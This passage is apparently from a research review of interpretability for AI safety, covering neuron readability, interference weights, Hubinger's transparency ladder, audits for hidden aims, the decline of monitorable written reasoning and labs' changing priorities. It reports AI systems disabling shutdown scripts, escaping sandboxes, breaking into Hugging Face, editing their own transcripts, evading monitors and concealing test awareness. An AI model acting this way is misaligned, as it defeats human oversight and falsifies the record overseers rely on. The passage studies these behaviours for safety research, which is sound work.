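| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had a good label, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma would still involve 286,000 active neurons and the connections between them. The neuron counts don't refute Cammarata, who never claimed that larger models use fewer neurons. If neurons become more specific as a model grows, the model may well need more of them at once.

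The group also questioned Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons kept. Tigges and colleagues had left the "shared expert" in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B untouched. It is active on every token, and counting it raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

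Neurons in a mixture of experts may also look readable partly because the router has already sorted the tokens, a doubt that applied to Herbst and colleagues' results too. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with an automatic grouping of similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. The group has not repeated this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity. It also has not tested the 90% claim, for which it plans a separate labelling study.

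### What neurons add to the output

Researchers outside Goodfire also found neurons more readable than expected. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron writes to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

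In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge spread over many neurons can still be readable.

The John neuron complicates the idea that a neuron has one main job. It is polysemantic in its inputs but has one simple function in its output, and a researcher needs both descriptions to know when it will act and what it will do. Shone and Dunlap also used the Jacobian lens to read the outputs, so even here people need a tool to read the model's own parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

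Even if neurons are this readable, superposition might still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more. She argues that superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. As further evidence, she cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, in which the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons. On this view, each neuron could be readable even if the connections between neurons are not.

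### Interference weights

Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had studied such connections in August in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

Researchers can measure how one part of the model directly affects another by multiplying the weights that write to the residual stream by the weights that read from it. The result is a "virtual weight" for each pair of parts. About 16.8 million virtual weights connect input tokens to possible next tokens, but only about 2.1 million parameters determine them. The virtual weights therefore can't all be set independently, and creating useful ones also creates others. The team calls these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

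The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, and any remaining effect makes the predictions worse. Someone who read the weights directly would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions".

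The team used two measures to distinguish such weights from useful ones. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts under the model's probabilities p. If the weight affects only one token's score, the variance is a²p(1 − p). A weight that adds 2 to the score of a token with probability one in a million then has an effectiveness of about 0.000002 on that text. A weight that adds 0.5 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, 13,000 times as high.

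*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers ablate the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight, since removing that weight lowers the loss. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of whether a connection is useful, but it takes a lot of computation. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even the sign of its helpfulness can be hard to establish.

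Sorting by effectiveness largely solved the problem with "IN". The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token, and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". But large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters.

To study the whole model, the team replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones in the middle of the range.

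The remaining description was still very large. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Counting only those whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero still leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. The team estimates that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

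This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, because Turner, Wu and Batson used transcoder features in place of neurons, and some of those features were themselves polysemantic. They also think better units might give a much sparser description. Their model was tiny, and its loss was still falling when training ended. But the connection from "IN" to "utions" can't be a transcoder error, because it runs between two tokens, whose meanings nobody disputes. It shows that readable parts can have connections that aren't useful.

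Tigges and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tracing circuits on real text, where an idle connection has little effect. But their account covers only the kinds of text they traced, and a connection that other paths normally outweigh could become important on an unusual input. Weight-sparse training deals with interference weights more directly by leaving far fewer connections in the model.

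### If the claim holds

If most neurons in ordinary language models turn out to be readable, neurons would be a much better starting point than a learned dictionary, since they have no reconstruction error and don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed. There would also be less reason to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for a model with sparse weights, at least for anyone who mainly wants readable units rather than readable connections.

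Even if the claim is true, readability would not be a dependable property of neural networks. Nobody designed the improvements to InceptionV1 to make it easier to read. In the same experiment, almost none of the last-layer neurons were readable in one architecture, while nearly all were readable in another of the same size trained on the same data. Jermyn and colleagues had found a similar difference between toy networks that varied only in their learning rate, even though their loss was the same. A company that adopts a new architecture because it performs better could lose the readable neurons without noticing.

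The public evidence also comes from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on leading companies' unpublished architectures. Testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to transfer, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become standard.

Developers could reduce this risk by auditing the neurons of every new model and treating a drop in readability as a defect. This would make readability a requirement instead of leaving it to chance, and the audit would take far fewer resources than training a sparse model. But once developers select models by a readability score, they need to check weak activations as well as strong ones. SoLU made neurons look cleaner at their strongest activations, while other features passed through as small activations.

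## 2022 to December 2026: what each approach offers AI safety

Even if an audit showed that nearly every neuron in a model had one main function, developers might still not know whether the model was safe to use. They would also need to know how it would behave in untested situations and whether it was pursuing a hidden goal. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) sets out what interpretability would have to achieve before developers could use it to answer such questions.

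### Hubinger's ladder of goals

Most circuit research aims at what Hubinger calls best-case transparency, in which researchers pick one part of a model, such as an attention head that copies the type of a quotation mark, and explain it. Worst-case transparency concerns the whole model. To show that a model doesn't plan ahead anywhere, for example, researchers have to account for every part of it, including the parts they can't yet explain.

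Hubinger also distinguishes three uses of interpretability tools. People can inspect a finished model, work out how training produced what they see in it or, more ambitiously, train the model on a tool's output. The third use helps only if the tool remains accurate during that training. The difficulty also depends on whether the model is deceptive, which for Hubinger means that it understands the training process and behaves well to get through it.

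These distinctions give eight levels, with higher numbers for what Hubinger expects to be harder.

| What researchers can do | Individual parts | Whole model, if not deceptive | Whole model, even if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train on a tool's output and still trust the tool | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Level 7 fills two cells because Hubinger suspects that people could understand a deceptive model only by watching it develop. Such a model could avoid detection without knowing how its inspectors' tools work, by behaving well and thinking about deception as little as possible until something very unusual happened. Hubinger compares this with a person learning to beat a lie detector.

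Tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, so users can't rely on them to check whether a model is deceptive. To get around this, Hubinger proposes reaching level 6 and using it to train models that lack something deception requires, such as planning far into the future. The plan fails if a model can be deceptive without it.

Hubinger expected models with a transparent architecture to be important but not sufficient, and left them out of most of the tree. These models appear at level 4, where designers may restrict a model to make it easier to check, as long as it stays competitive. On this view, intrinsic design shortens the search through a model but doesn't remove the need for one.

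### Ruling out a hidden aim

If a company says that its film-recommending language model has no hidden aim of promoting one studio, it is making a worst-case claim, because a single mechanism anywhere in the model could make the claim false.

The company first has to decide what would count as such an aim, since the model might praise the studio only because its training texts did. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, wants to train an AI assistant to answer such questions, including whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The assistant would first turn the question into a criterion that people can test. Here, the criterion might be that the model recommends a film more often when the description names the studio, and that this preference shrinks when the prompt mentions an auditor.

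A post hoc investigation would look for neurons, features or directions that respond to the studio, then change them and watch the recommendations. If the investigators find a mechanism and the recommendations change as predicted, they have good evidence of the aim. If they find nothing, everything depends on how likely they were to find the aim if it existed. Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that the aim exists, and its search would detect it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is

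(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

With a search that detects only half of such aims, it is 5.3%.

Researchers can plant hidden goals in models to estimate the detection rate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe an exercise in which one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. They think the exercise was valuable, but point out that the investigators also had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful methods therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

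Later work addressed part of this weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. But because training directly rewards accurate reconstruction and not true descriptions, the two copies could settle on a description that is false when read as English but still lets the second copy reconstruct the activation. The team therefore checked its case studies with independent methods.

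Shone and Dunlap also narrowed the search, by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It should work best if fine-tuning introduced the hidden aim, because the comparison would reveal less about an aim the earlier version already had.

Even a perfect record on planted aims leaves a good deal of doubt. If investigators find 20 out of 20, they can be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than

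1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

of such aims. That figure also applies only to aims like the planted ones. An aim that arose by accident during ordinary training might have a very different form inside the model.

Tools that read activations are also limited to showing what is active on the texts investigators try. A model might promote the studio only in the month before an awards ceremony. If none of the test prompts mentions a date, the mechanism may never become active. Reading the weights could reveal it without the right prompt, because the weights always contain it. This seems to be the best argument for intrinsic design in this task, since designers can make weights much easier to read than those of an ordinary model.

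To support the same claim, a model with named variables would need those variables to account for nearly all of its output on every input. A high average is not enough, because a model with 99.9% average coverage could have full coverage on 999 words and none on the thousandth, which might be the title of the recommended film.

For a single recommendation, the residual (whatever the variables leave out) can be too small to change the result. Suppose the studio's film scores 2.0 points above the next film, and the residual supplies 0.5 of those points. Without the residual, the film would still be 1.5 points ahead, so the named variables were enough to produce the choice. If the residual supplied 2.5 points, removing it would reverse the recommendation. To support the general claim, the company would have to show that the residual never changes the recommendation, including on prompts it hasn't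 tried.

The variables' names must also be accurate, since a leaky variable called "award-winning films" could carry information about the studio without the user noticing. Steerling-8B is still far from supporting such a claim, because an opaque transformer computes its concepts and, on average, about an eighth of a word's score comes from the residual.

Sparse weights offer a different kind of support, which doesn't always depend on labeling the network's parts. If no chain of nonzero weights leads from the studio's name to the recommendation, the name can't affect it, whatever the parts in between mean. But the model could still identify the studio's films by their directors. Researchers would have to understand much more of the network to rule out every such route, and most of the nonzero weights in existing sparse models have no reliable description.

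A commenter on a post by OpenAI's Leo Gao thinks this difficulty is fundamental. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which means understanding all of the model's detail. This seems right for claims that something is absent. For now, either approach can provide evidence for or against such a claim, but neither can guarantee it.

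### Explaining what a deployed model did

Finding out why a model misbehaved is usually easier, because investigators start from a known failure and one well-tested mechanism may be enough to explain it. Post hoc tools also have an advantage because they apply to the model in use, whereas a separate readable model might not make the same mistake, or might make it for another reason.

Nanda and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better here than the simple direction.

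The direction might have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness. Subtracting it would then have caused some of the bad behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they list it as something to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used their descriptions of activations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

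Investigators don't always need to examine a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They investigated no further because their explanation had correctly predicted the effect of this change. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

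Post hoc tools also lose their advantage if nobody can run the model. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) examines the reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an AI evaluation group. Henry writes that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that neither report mentions activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

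The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Activations saved at the time would have given the investigators a second source, presumably harder for the agents to edit. But Henry also notes that current tools may not have handled long episodes involving many agents.

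A readable model would have some advantages if a company deployed it, because people can change the same parts that explain its output. Guide Labs tested this on Steerling-8B with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. It suppressed concepts linked to the harm, or copied in the pattern of concepts that accompanies the answer "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that led to harmful output fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this was a larger improvement than a version of Llama 8B gained from training on 10,000 corrective examples.

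The result shows that the concepts give people some control, but it is much weaker evidence that they identify the cause of harmful answers. Copying the pattern for a refusal should reduce harmful answers whatever caused them. It might also make the model refuse harmless questions, for which Guide Labs gives no figures. The comparison also involves two different base models. The method would not be enough by itself, since almost three in ten attempts produced harmful answers.

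### The decline of written reasoning

The Gemini explanation and the July investigation both relied on written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. For a longer calculation, it can write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of how the model reaches its answer, and people can read it. This makes written reasoning a partly intrinsic form of transparency, although developers adopted it mainly because it made models more capable.

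A model's written reasoning has always been an incomplete record of its computation, because the model may leave out some of that computation or describe it inaccurately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now reports that this reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests of new models to track the properties that monitorability depends on, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

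The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

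Another test measured whether models could escape a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

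Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. OpenAI's report on the July incident, as Henry quotes it, says that the company's current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitoring wasn't running at the time. But a monitor that reads text can catch only what the model writes, and the maths results suggest that models can leave out much longer stretches of calculation than before.

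A concept module or a sparse circuit would be a more deliberate form of transparency than written reasoning, because designers choose it and can measure its coverage. But the decline shows that a readable path remains informative only while the model has to use it. If another path, such as a large residual, can perform the same computation, later improvements in capability could shift more of the computation there.

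### Cost and later training

The safety benefits of a readable model depend on somebody deploying it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged some progress on such models but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable ones. Sparse weights, for example, take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Even a smaller disadvantage could discourage deployment. If a company's readable model does worse than its ordinary one on the tasks customers pay for, the company has a strong reason to sell the ordinary one and use the readable one for research.

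This objection is weaker where an ordinary model is more capable than the job requires. A bank sorting customer complaints may not need the best available model, and Rudin's rule about high-stakes decisions would apply there unchanged. The objection is stronger for the models that most worry safety researchers, because their danger comes largely from capabilities that weaker models lack.

Later training is a second pressure on a model's readability. Companies usually train a model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and neither goal rewards it for staying readable. For instance, Steerling-8B's named and discovered concepts became more strongly correlated when Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions. This is only one measure of one model, but a developer who audited only the earlier version would miss such a change.

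More encouragingly, Shone and Dunlap found that in ordinary models, fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds widely, the labels from one audit would remain a useful starting point after further training, and auditors could concentrate on the neurons that changed most. But most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide that knowledge instead of removing it. A neuron could therefore keep its label while training changed when the model used it.

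Some kinds of built-in structure are easier to preserve during later training than others. Developers can keep zero weights at zero under any training procedure, though this may restrict what the model can still learn, and the remaining weights can take on new roles. Named concepts need more attention, because they keep their meanings only if the new training continues to reinforce them. Developers would need labelled examples at every stage, or at least a new test of the names after each one.

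### Training on an interpretability signal

If developers train a model until a tool no longer detects an unwanted property, the model may still have that property. Hubinger gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins. Developers add a term to the training loss that rewards the model whenever their tool detects no concern for coins. Training might remove the concern, or it might only change how the model represents it, so that the tool no longer detects it. Both outcomes get the same reward, and the developers can no longer use the tool to tell them apart.

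A model trained to remove a property that an interpretability tool detects can learn to hide the property instead, without intending to. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, and hiding a property from an imperfect tool may take a smaller adjustment than removing it. In 2022, Hubinger described progress on tools that could withstand such training as essentially nonexistent.

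Discarding a model that fails an inspection is less risky than training it to pass. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah valued inspection before deployment as a "mulligan", a second try after a bad golf shot, as long as the model wasn't trying to deceive the tools. If 10% of training runs produce the hidden aim and the search detects 90% of cases, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of having the aim. If 90% of runs produce it, the chance is 47%. These figures hold however many models the company rejected first, provided that each attempt is independent and developers don't adjust the training to pass the search.

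The case for using interpretability during training is nevertheless serious. Goodfire's *intentional design* compares current training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, with a steering wheel that isn't properly connected and turns only once every few hours. Developers see a model's behaviour after the fact, and their examples often fail to specify what it should learn. With a signal from inside the model, they could notice much earlier that it is learning the wrong thing. Goodfire sells this kind of work, but its criticism of ordinary training is fair.

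Nanda and colleagues describe a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang in which every training example contained a misleading cue, so no choice of examples could teach the model to ignore it. The researchers found the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept and removed them during fine-tuning. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. It avoids the most direct form of Hubinger's problem because it doesn't reward the model for a good reading from a tool. The model could still learn the cue through some other direction, so the researchers had to judge the method by the model's later behaviour.

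Hubinger thinks the best protection would be to understand each change that training makes. Researchers could then see whether a change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool. Until that is possible, it seems wise to keep some tools out of training and use them only for checking. This helps most if the tools fail in different ways, and two probes trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same things.

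Intrinsic designs face this problem more directly than post hoc methods, since many of them include a measure of readability in the training loss. In concept leakage, for example, a network can make a variable match its concept label while also using that variable for something else. A limit on the number of nonzero weights is safer in one respect, because a network can't appear to meet the limit without actually meeting it, but a network that meets it can still be hard to understand.

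### The case against full reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field's basic goal is probably out of reach. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job.

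They also point out that much of a model's size goes into unusual cases that no simple rule handles, and that these are often where the dangers lie. A short explanation leaves these cases out, so it may be least reliable when people need it most. This fits the film example well, since a summary would omit an aim that takes effect once a year.

The argument from size is weaker. A model might store millions of facts by a few methods that people could learn, just as one sentence can explain how to use a long telephone directory. Whether a few such methods also account for how it handles unusual cases is an open question. The question applies to readable designs as much as to post hoc work, because a readable model that matches the best ordinary ones has to handle the same unusual cases.

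Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with several disappointing results. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their account became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. These are fair criticisms of particular results, although the essay appeared before the sparse transformers and the 2026 work on neurons.

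They instead favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The method is still post hoc, but it works at a coarser level than neurons and circuits. It lets people influence the properties they thought to look for, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

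### What the laboratories chose

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of the evidence in a December 2025 post. Nanda, who leads the team, had told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that September that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. In the post, Nanda and colleagues say that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, and that most existing techniques work poorly on long reasoning and on models that act as agents. They think networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that the field's successes came from the clear structure.

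Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, they concluded that internals were worth studying intensively, but for narrower purposes. Their team now starts with a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models that should show whether a method is helping. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning. The team reached this position partly because it had spent months improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without learning whether the features were useful. It still considers full reverse engineering one of several reasonable bets.

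A commenter objected that people who make important discoveries can rarely say in advance what those discoveries will be good for, citing Newton, who could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. The team accepts that open-ended research sometimes produces the largest advances, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they argue that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so one more person would probably achieve more by starting from a practical problem.

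Four days later, Leo Gao (2025) defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers but was giving a personal opinion, not the company's. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can support a misleading story for a long time, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

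Gao disputes the idea that researchers can't measure progress toward full understanding. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, but researchers can use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. As an example of progress, he compares a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for a simple language task with OpenAI's sparse models. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and didn't include an explanation of the MLPs. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

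The comparison favours the sparse models because OpenAI trained them to have small circuits, while the 2022 team studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this, and also that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Since the approach can't scale to the largest models, he hopes researchers could learn enough from a fully understood model as capable as GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, to build an understandable GPT-2. This could take many years, and Gao says full understanding may be impossible.

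*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important but misses something else. It credits the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data. The two sides disagreed less than the posts' titles suggest. Neither wanted the other to stop, and they differed mainly over what an additional researcher should work on.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the pragmatic direction a year later. Its main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on newer ways of describing how models think.

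One reason was the decline of written reasoning. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey concludes that methods for reading activations have become more urgent. Another reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal actions that their instructions ruled out. Investigators wanted to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and the interpretability team had spent much of its time helping them.

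This change favours post hoc methods over readable designs, whatever their long-term merits, because a company can apply a new way of reading activations to the model it already has. A new architecture can help only with models the company hasn't trained yet, and someone would first have to show that it works at their scale.
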